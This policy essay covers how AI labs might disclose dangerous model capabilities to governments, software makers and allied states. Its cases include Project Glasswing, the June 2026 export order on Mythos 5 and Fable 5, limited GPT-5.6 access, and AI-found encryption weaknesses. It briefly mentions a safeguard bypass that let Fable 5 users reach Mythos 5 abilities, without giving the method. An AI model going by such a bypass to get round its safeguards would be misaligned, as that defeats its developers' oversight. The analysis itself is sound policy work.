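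Their main example is close to the hospital case. A lab discovers partway through training that its model is much better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the finding and alerts the National Security Council while the lab tightens its security. Agencies and the lab then use the model to find flaws in several industries' systems so companies can patch them. A year later, an adversary of the United States trains a similar model, attacks, and achieves very little.

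The example's weak point is the year it assumes, since rivals now catch up on hacking within months. It also assumes that companies patch the vulnerabilities the model finds, which open-source maintainers have struggled to do. Both problems are reasons to tell defenders sooner, so they support the proposal more than they undermine it.

O'Brien and colleagues say the plan can work only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A lab that recruits dozens of companies to fix their software will find it hard to keep the capability secret. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly on the day it shared the model, so the plan then depended on keeping the model away from attackers.

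The same report explains why labs may prefer to say nothing. They fear that an agency will leak their trade secrets. A lab whose model works out classified nuclear information could be in legal trouble for possessing it. Sharing test results with rivals might also break antitrust law. In 2024 the US government had no central office for voluntary reports, so a willing lab would first have had to find out whom to call.

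Later efforts have filled in parts of the plan. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports and a coordination system for outsiders who find flaws in AI models, mostly so that AI companies could fix them. A lab can now report the hospital flaw to Gold Eagle. The nearest channel for reporting that its model can find ten thousand more is the early-access scheme in Executive Order 14409, which has no published plan for telling defenders.

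### Project Glasswing and the fight over 70 more users

Anthropic was already talking to US officials when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, later said that Amodei came to Washington that month and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had alarmed people, though he conceded there was "some truth" in it, as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

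Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Most were companies that could repair widely used software or had a lot to protect. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) gives the number as about 40, perhaps because it leaves out the launch partners. Some government agencies also got access, including the NSA, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials and the companies that could repair the software therefore heard at about the same time.

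Within weeks Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model. It also proposed giving about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House opposed this, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Administration officials told the company they were worried about security. One source said some officials also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

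The security worry was reasonable. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over a few months, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. But Anthropic could cut off an intruder, and each new member could also repair software that others depend on. Whether the expansion was worth the extra risk depends on who the 70 new members were. It might be worth it for a company that maintains hospital equipment, but not for a bank that only wanted to check its own website.

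The worry about computing power is harder to defend as a reason for keeping others out, because the government was acting as a customer that wanted better service. Its claim to the scarce capacity would be much stronger if CISA used it to protect federal networks than if the NSA used it to search foreign systems, which would delay defenders so that spies could work faster. A lab should at least ask which agency needs the capacity and what for, and it could reserve a fixed share for defenders.

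*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded Glasswing in early June. But the administration had more influence over the next model, Mythos 5. Anthropic took it offline that month after an order barred foreign nationals from using it. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use it again.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partner list

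The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers at the administration's request. AsiaOne says the administration had approved the customers, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. The public still can't be sure whether OpenAI asked officials for permission or just informed them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The twelve-day delay was worth it if officials learned something that helped them protect hospitals, but outsiders don't know whether they did.

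In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A reprint, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the White House approves releases. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* reports that the official also said cooperation was voluntary and companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

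The denial may be legally accurate. Just Security argues that the June order couldn't have created mandatory licensing without a statute. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government forced a rival's models offline, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes the scheme as preapproval.

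The administration has a fair argument for some say over who the first users are. A lab earns money from its customers and may trust them too easily, and officials may know that a foreign intelligence service has already infiltrated one of them. That would justify objecting to a named company, with a reason the lab can check, but not keeping a secret list.

Companies wanted to be on the list even though they couldn't find out much about it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly admit his own party's national committee before an election and exclude the other party's. This is a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it has happened. Publishing the criteria for membership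 would make such abuse much harder and let a hospital supplier apply.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The milestones the White House announced in early December deal with the labs' own controls and audits and leave both questions open.

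Some rules may come from national standards. In November the administration's AI task force discussed standards for labs to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapses, company lawyers will have a new reason to advise labs not to share information with anyone.

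### Comparing the three orders

The cases suggest what each order protects and how it can go wrong:

| Order | What it protects | Where it fails | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government first | Public networks, and the chance to connect a finding with secret intelligence | An agency may exploit the flaw or delay the people who could repair it | GPT-5.6 |
| Repairers first | The time needed to write a patch, and secrecy from the home government's spies | Public defenders can't prepare, and foreign repairers may tell their own governments | Spectre and Meltdown |
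| Both at once | Repair and preparation together, with neither side able to bury the finding | More people can leak it, and officials may start to decide who else hears | Mythos Preview |

GPT-5.6 fits its row only roughly, because OpenAI was giving the government a say over access to the model rather than reporting a particular flaw.

For the hospital flaw, telling the operating system's maker and a cyber-defence agency at the same time is best if the lab tells them different things. The maker needs the working method on the first day, while the agency can start with a general warning and a rough date for the patch. This would have avoided most of the trouble over Spectre and Meltdown without giving the NSA a working attack. If the lab has strong reason to distrust the agency even with a warning, it can tell the maker a few weeks earlier.

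A developer should tell a government first when only a government can act. If a model becomes good at designing dangerous pathogens, for example, no software company can fix the problem with a patch, so officials would have to get DNA suppliers to screen orders and ask health agencies to prepare. The same applies if attackers are already inside hospital networks and an agency can order the networks disconnected.

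When a model has a hacking capability, the lab needs both software makers, who can repair their own products, and a government agency, which can warn thousands of hospitals that have never heard of the lab. The lab can brief a testing office and a cyber-defence agency on the day it gives the first makers access, and tell them who those makers are. It should also agree with officials in advance how long they have to object to a new user and what reasons count. Otherwise it may end up negotiating over access for 70 defenders while the flaws in their software remain unfixed.

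## Sharing with allied governments

Hospitals in Manchester and Melbourne also run the flawed operating system, so a lab that has told the software's maker and its own country's cyber-defence agency still has to decide what to tell other governments. It can tell allied governments directly or leave that to its home government.

### Two routes to an ally

Direct contact is quick, and it lets the lab explain the danger in its own words and answer questions, for example by phoning Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The lab can also set conditions and hear whether the agency accepts them. But the lab may have no secure line to a ministry it has never dealt with, and its home government may forbid the call.

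The home government already has secure channels to its closest allies, especially those in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It can add its own intelligence to the warning, such as which foreign networks attackers have already entered. But it also decides whether and when to send the warning, and how much to leave out. It may want something in return, and the lab may never find out whether it sent the warning.

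A warning can reach an allied government either directly from the lab or through the lab's home government. Access to a model nearly always has to come from the lab, because the lab runs the servers. The home government can therefore block an ally's access much more easily than it can provide it.

For the hospital flaw, the lab should probably send a short warning directly to allied cyber-defence agencies, so that one slow official can't leave a whole country uninformed. It should also tell its home government that it has done so, which lets that government follow up with intelligence the lab doesn't have.

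### How originator control can leave an ally exposed

When an intelligence agency shares a secret, the recipient must get the agency's consent before passing it on. This rule, called originator control, helps protect sources, because a report can reveal who supplied it. Agencies would share much less without that protection.

Suppose a British agency learns from an informant that a criminal gang knows about the hospital flaw. It tells the NSA under originator control. The NSA knows that Canadian hospitals run the same version of the system, but it needs Britain's consent to tell Canada. Britain hesitates because few people in the gang know about the flaw, so the informant might be exposed if Canadian hospitals suddenly disconnected their machines. The gang attacks a hospital in Toronto on the sixth day, and Britain consents on the tenth. Everyone followed the rules, but Canada was not warned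 before the attack, even though two of its closest partners knew of the danger.

The problem gets worse when a warning draws on secrets from several agencies. If three agencies must consent, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so within a week, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Agencies can reduce the problem by writing a second version that leaves out the source. For example, the instruction "Install this update by Friday" reveals little about an informant. The supplier can also consent in advance to some disclosures, such as any warning that would protect lives.

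A lab that supplies a secret can impose a similar rule by contract, which may cause the same problem. The lab has good reasons to require confidentiality from an agency before disclosing the hospital flaw, but an agency that has promised to tell nobody can't warn Australia. The agreement should therefore let the agency give allied cyber-defenders a general warning at once and the technical details once a patch exists. It should also require the agency to tell the lab who received them.

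### The order barring foreign nationals

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on the code of most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. A week later the company released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to only a small number of partners for defensive work.

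At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and on the company's own staff. The letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required a government licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

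US export controls usually cover things that leave the country, but they also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export". A customer could break the order without noticing, because company software often sends requests to a model automatically, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to reporting relayed by GovCon Wire.

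The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from specified countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the finding of risk had some factual basis but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on those grounds. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

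On 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that applies to emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

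The government partly relented on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list named more than 100 organisations, all American. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* adds that these organisations and Anthropic could let their foreign employees use the model. A British engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 while Britain's cyber-defenders could not. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

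### How long the exclusion lasted

The dates in Lutnick's letters and Anthropic's announcements show that the order lasted 18 days and that the first exceptions came after 14. Accounts of how long the administration took to partly reverse the order range from two weeks to "a couple of months". The longest figure is wrong, and comes from Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a compiled version of an Australian newspaper report.

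The longer figure may combine two separate periods. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Australia's government got it about eight weeks later, in early June. But Anthropic was limiting the release in stages during those weeks, and the June order hadn't yet been written.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The company said on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations and was still working with the government to restore access for other domestic and international partners. An update the next day says that access to both models "is now restored", but doesn't mention allies. Allied partners therefore went without Mythos 5 for at least 18 days, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published a date for the return of their access.

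Allies may have lost less access than the headlines suggested. Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models, which should have left Mythos Preview available to the organisations that had just received it. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days. Still, The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* reported that permissions allies had spent months securing "evaporated overnight". *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in the newsletter aspicts, found that the reaction abroad was mostly about the precedent. Allies that have built their defences around an American model now know they can lose access to it in an evening.

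### What each ally received

Testing and defence require different kinds of access. A testing institute needs a model for a few weeks before release, and only for a small team. A defender can wait until the release but then needs the model for months, with enough computing power to search all of its own code. A government can have one kind of access without the other, and in 2026 few allies clearly had both.

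| Ally | Testing before release | Use in defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but got no early access to Mythos 5.1 | The government had Mythos Preview before June |
| Australia | Unclear | The government and some companies got Mythos Preview in early June |
| Canada and New Zealand | Unclear | Organisations in both reportedly got Mythos Preview in June |
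| Japan and South Korea | Unclear | The same |
| European Union | Unclear | Organisations in at least seven member states reportedly got Mythos Preview in June; the EU itself had an OpenAI model by July |

The information about Australia's access comes from *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a page on Australian MP Kate Chaney's website. According to the page, only the American and British governments and about 50 American companies had Mythos Preview before then. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays the list of other countries from a Financial Times report with one unnamed source. The list names countries rather than agencies, so a Japanese power company may have had the model while Japan's government did not.

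Less is publicly known about what OpenAI gave allied governments. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still talking to Anthropic about getting Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). OpenAI didn't say whether any of the first customers for GPT-5.6 were foreign.

The June order ended both kinds of access to the new models. The Economist reported that AISI lost access along with everyone else, though it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards weeks earlier. The White House's request that autumn to withhold new models from AISI was narrower. It concerned testing before release and didn't stop British hospitals from using released models.

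A "defensive use" condition also doesn't guarantee defensive use when the user is an intelligence agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which welcomed the June expansion, both protects Australian networks and spies on foreign ones. A lab should ask the Directorate the same questions about who will see the results as it would ask the NSA.

### Arguments for letting allies in

Allied countries run much of the same software as the United States, and some of the companies that maintain it are abroad. If a German supplier can't search its own code for flaws, American hospitals that use the code stay exposed too. This is a good argument for giving suppliers access, wherever they are, but a weaker one for giving it to an allied agency that only wants to check its own ministries' systems.

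Allies also defend one another, and it is hard for them to prepare for an attack by a model their experts can't examine. While the order was in force, the Five Eyes issued a rare joint warning about AI models that could cripple governments and businesses. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Four of the five governments had no access at the time to the strongest American model.

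Independent testing also helps the home country. If one testing team has a 30% chance of finding a particular way around a model's safeguards, two such teams working independently have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²). In practice they share methods, so the gain is smaller. But Amazon's researchers found the bypass behind the June order after Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours looking for one, which suggests that an extra team is worth having.

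Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat helping to lead a push for stricter AI regulation, told an Australian journalist that the US government shouldn't have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes allies. She said the United States relies on them, and she wants a shared "Western stack" of software, with priority access for Australia. Her case is strongest for cyber-defence agencies, which could have used the model to protect networks that American forces also depend on. But it isn't a reason to put Australia ahead of other allies such as Japan.

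### Arguments for keeping them out

Each additional recipient creates another way for a model or a secret to leak. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed Trahan's remarks but said he understood why American officials and companies want to be careful. Mint, citing WIRED, reports that the American government acted after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials believed had ties to China. If they were right, South Korea's status as an ally did not guarantee that sharing the model with a company there was safe.

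Lutnick gave a similar reason, saying he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon's bypass made this risk more pressing because it suggested that anyone with a Fable 5 account might get some of Mythos 5's abilities. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic didn't mention a refusal.

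Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability specialist, also reviewed the report and thought the techniques mainly helped defenders. Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick lifted the ban after the company "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

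Fear of diversion justifies vetting organisations, which is roughly what the government did with its list on 26 June, but not sorting people by nationality. The order treated AISI and a Russian spy agency alike, and it would have allowed an American with ties to China to keep using the models. Hackers can also buy American identities on the black market, as Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told The Economist.

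Differences in law are a better reason for caution. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, could oblige a German company to tell several governments about an exploited flaw. An allied agency may also be free to do things that the lab's contract with its home government rules out, such as spying on Americans. The lab can address some of this by writing the same purpose limits into its agreements with allies, but those agreements can't override an ally's statutes.

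Finally, the home government can use access as bargaining power. According to Axios, the White House judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to models. A government may reasonably ask for something in return for a scarce and expensive tool. Bargaining over a warning is much worse, because the people at risk are patients who have no part in the negotiation, and giving a warning takes almost no money or effort.

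The lab has no duty to help its government bargain, but it must obey the law. Axios notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### The Quebec Agreement and the McMahon Act

Britain has lost access to an American secret before. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined Britain's atomic bomb research to the much larger Manhattan Project. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent.

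The last promise worked much like originator control, except that each country could veto sharing any information about the project, including information the other had supplied. It caused trouble with France, whose scientists had done some of the early work. In late 1944 Britain let one of them, Hans von Halban, visit Paris, where he told a former colleague a little about the project. Leslie Groves, the American general in charge, was furious and regarded the visit as a breach.

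Three years after the Quebec Agreement, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It barred the government from sharing most atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Both governments had kept the agreement secret, so most members of Congress had never heard of it when they voted. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

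The Economist's comparison with June 2026 partly holds. In both cases Britain had contributed to the work, had relied on promises from people who couldn't bind the whole American government, and lost access with no exception for an ally. Some allies drew the same conclusion Britain had in the 1940s. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, told The Economist that every nation would now ask what it needs "to achieve sovereignty".

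But the US government owned the secret in 1946, whereas the 2026 model belonged to a private company, so the government couldn't cut off its allies without acting through Anthropic. When Anthropic complied in the only way it could, American agencies lost the model too. The company also has its own reasons to serve allies, who are customers. It is considering training future models in Australia, though American export rules might still apply there, and it employs many foreigners. Helen Toner of Georgetown University called the June approach "totally untenable" over the long term, because a lab that can't let its foreign staff use its models can hardly do research.

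AI secrets also last for less time than nuclear ones did. Britain needed about six years to catch up after the McMahon Act cut it off in 1946. Rival labs now match a new hacking model within months, and the EU already had a weaker substitute from OpenAI. A cut-off therefore does less damage now, provided the ally has another supplier. If Washington restricts all the American labs at once, the ally has far fewer alternatives. Anton Leicht, now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that an administration that denied an ally access to Fable would sell it enough chips to build a copy.

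The Quebec Agreement was secret, so legislators who didn't know about it had no reason to hesitate before breaking it. An ally that depends on a lab's private assurance, or on an understanding between spy agencies, runs the same risk and would be safer with a published agreement that Congress has seen.

### When the home government forbids the warning

Suppose criminals may find the hospital flaw within weeks, an American intelligence agency wants to keep using it, and the government orders the lab not to tell any foreign government. British hospitals need the warning. The lab wants to obey the law and protect the patients.

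The developer should first check what the order covers. The June order restricted who could use the models. The think tank R Street says in *The Fable Fiasco* that the order did not stop an American from asking a model a question and sending the answer to a foreigner. If that is right, an American employee could lawfully have told Britain about a flaw that Mythos 5 had found. But a different order could forbid this, as could a secrecy clause in a contract, or classification rules if part of the information came from an agency. Sharing a general warning is legally safer than sharing a working exploit, and a warning may be all that the hospitals need at first.

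If the order does cover the warning, the lab can apply for permission to send the shortest useful version. It can also ask the government to send the warning through its own channels, without naming the lab or the component. Officials might accept this because it reveals little, but they may not reply. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and a lab facing a similar order would not know when to expect an answer.

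The best option is often for the operating system's maker to repair the flaw. A patch protects hospitals in every country, and the lab doesn't have to tell any foreign government about the flaw. An order written like the one in June would make this harder, because the maker probably employs foreign engineers and may itself be foreign. Patching also can't help much if it takes years, as it might with weak encryption.

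The lab can sue and ask the court to hear the case in private. Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon 27 days after Trump and Hegseth moved against it, which is fast for a court. If someone else would take four months on average to find the hospital flaw, there is still about a 20% chance (1 − e^(−27/122)) that they find it within 27 days. Another court might also side with the government, as the appeals court in Washington did.

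Cleared members of Congress can hear the full account without it becoming public. They can demand reasons from the agency and threaten its budget, but they can't authorise the warning. They may also be slow. By the time Kessler answered questions in July, the June order had already gone out.

An order to stay silent doesn't oblige the lab to assist, so the lab can still refuse to give the agency the exploit or a model that would help it use the flaw. Refusing puts some pressure on officials, but they may already have what they need, and they could try to compel the lab under the Defense Production Act.

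The lab shouldn't lie to the ally. If British officials ask whether it knows of a serious flaw in hospital software, it can say that it doesn't discuss such matters. This answer is honest and protects the secret only if the lab also gives it when it has nothing to hide, so the lab needs to adopt the practice before any order arrives.

None of these options ensures that the hospitals hear in time. Breaking the order might be right if thousands of lives were clearly at stake, but the lab's employees could go to prison, and its executives would be overriding a government on evidence nobody else had checked. The lab has much more freedom before a dispute starts. It could get its home government and its main allies to agree in advance that a general warning of a danger to life can go to all their cyber-defence agencies at once. This would make a ban harder to justify, although a later government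 could still override the agreement.

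## The encryption discoveries of late 2026

In late 2026 Britain's American partner warned it through classified channels about a dangerous AI discovery concerning encryption that people use every day. The labs involved apparently did not warn Britain themselves. The public still doesn't know which encryption methods are weak, how weak they are or when the labs found out.

### What encryption protects

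Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers, private messages and medical records, and related methods called digital signatures let a hospital's computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. Computers have usually agreed on a key with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that no ordinary computer is known to solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but uses problems that researchers believe are too hard for a quantum computer as well. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, as Cloudflare explains in *Prepping for post-quantum*, so a hospital that switches in 2030 would not protect the records it sent in 2026.

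The cryptographer Michele Mosca judges how urgent a switch to new encryption is by adding the years the data must stay secret to the years the migration will take. If the total is longer than the time until somebody can break the old method, some of the data will be exposed. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs four years to migrate is already late if the break comes within 24 years. If the hospital won't start migrating without a warning, each year that a lab or an agency stays silent adds a year to the total.

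### Anthropic's lattice papers

Most of the public alarm in November was about a different finding. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two American post-quantum standards depend on lattices, ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures). The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far longer than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is still "dramatically slower", according to the company's statement, reprinted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

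Outside experts agreed that the attack is impractical. Three told NPR that it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel still took the attack seriously. If NIST strengthened the standards by scaling them up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel also expects somebody to improve the attack soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

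Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing, so people who could check the work saw it first. It had done much the same in July with an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to American government and industry partners. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July. HAWK wasn't yet a standard, so publishing the attack put few people at risk, if any.

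The lattice papers caused more trouble because rumours got out first. Researchers heard about the main result after an MIT workshop in mid-November. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a lab with a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He later struck the comment out, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Elon Musk repeated a similar rumour, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claims, The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the labs' silence "a clown show". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to calm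 the public, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026).

Anthropic could have announced a few days earlier that its forthcoming papers didn't threaten any system in use. That would have given attackers almost no help. However, if a lab denies every false rumour, its failure to deny one reveals that the rumour is true, and Anthropic may already have known about a discovery that did affect systems in use.

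### From the labs to the public

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption methods in use today. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear whether this meant Anthropic's lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as those papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

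The early dates are all missing:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | Labs find weaknesses in encryption in use | American and British officials confirm a discovery but don't identify the algorithms |
| Unknown | The labs tell the US government | The NSA confirms this without naming the labs |
| Unknown, before 2 December | The NSA asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research | Press reports, unconfirmed |
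| Unknown, by 2 December | Technology firms get a briefing | Cloudflare's chief executive confirms that his company got one |
| Unknown, by 3 December | The NCSC hears from its US partner | The NCSC confirms this |
| 2 December | The NSA issues a warning and an advisory, and joins two other bodies in a separate statement | Public documents |
| Late on 2 December | Technology firms jointly call for faster migration | Public statement |
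| 3 December | The NCSC confirms the discovery | Whitehouse's briefing |

The events without dates may also have happened in a different order. Britain could have heard before the technology firms did, for example.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle signed the joint call, according to the Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it," and added that he couldn't yet give all the details. Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the government for more information. If so, the firms that have to replace much of the world's encryption knew something was wrong but didn't know enough to decide what to replace first.

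Outsiders can't tell whether officials warned the public promptly without knowing when the labs reported their findings. If the labs reported them in November, the warning came within weeks, but if they did so in the spring, hospitals lost half a year of a migration that was already going to be slow.

### How serious the threat is

The NSA wrote in its own announcement that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The same day, it said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters said in its report in The National that it could not reconcile the two statements.

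The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. It might affect nearly everyone in five years, or a few important systems today. Whitehouse went further and denied that there was any immediate threat. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which suggests that an attack would take a state's resources. The two American documents were also written for different readers. The NSA's advice is mainly for operators of classified and military networks, who have to assume that foreign spies are recording their traffic, while the joint statement was meant partly to calm everyone else.

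People have searched the advisory for clues about what is broken. It tells operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites and sign software, but those methods were already unapproved for national security systems. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that can't be upgraded yet. It also still requires the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected that the weak methods were 256-bit elliptic curves. The Financial Times cited two sources who said the discoveries had not compromised RSA-2048, the most widely used version. Cornelißen (2026) relays both claims in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. The claims are compatible, but no official has confirmed either.

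In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. That is true of the public evidence, but if the labs and the NSA were keeping such a discovery secret, there wouldn't be much public evidence of it.

### The reported request to stop

The New York Times reported on 3 December that, before the public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Its sources said any further work should stay within a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to Cornelißen, the Financial Times also reported the request, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December. The New York Times added that the NSA had spent months using AI to test encryption standards itself and was keeping the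 results secret.

If the request was real, it had a sensible purpose. A smaller team makes a leak less likely, and leaking an attack on an algorithm is worse than leaking an attack on one program, because thousands of programs may use the same algorithm.

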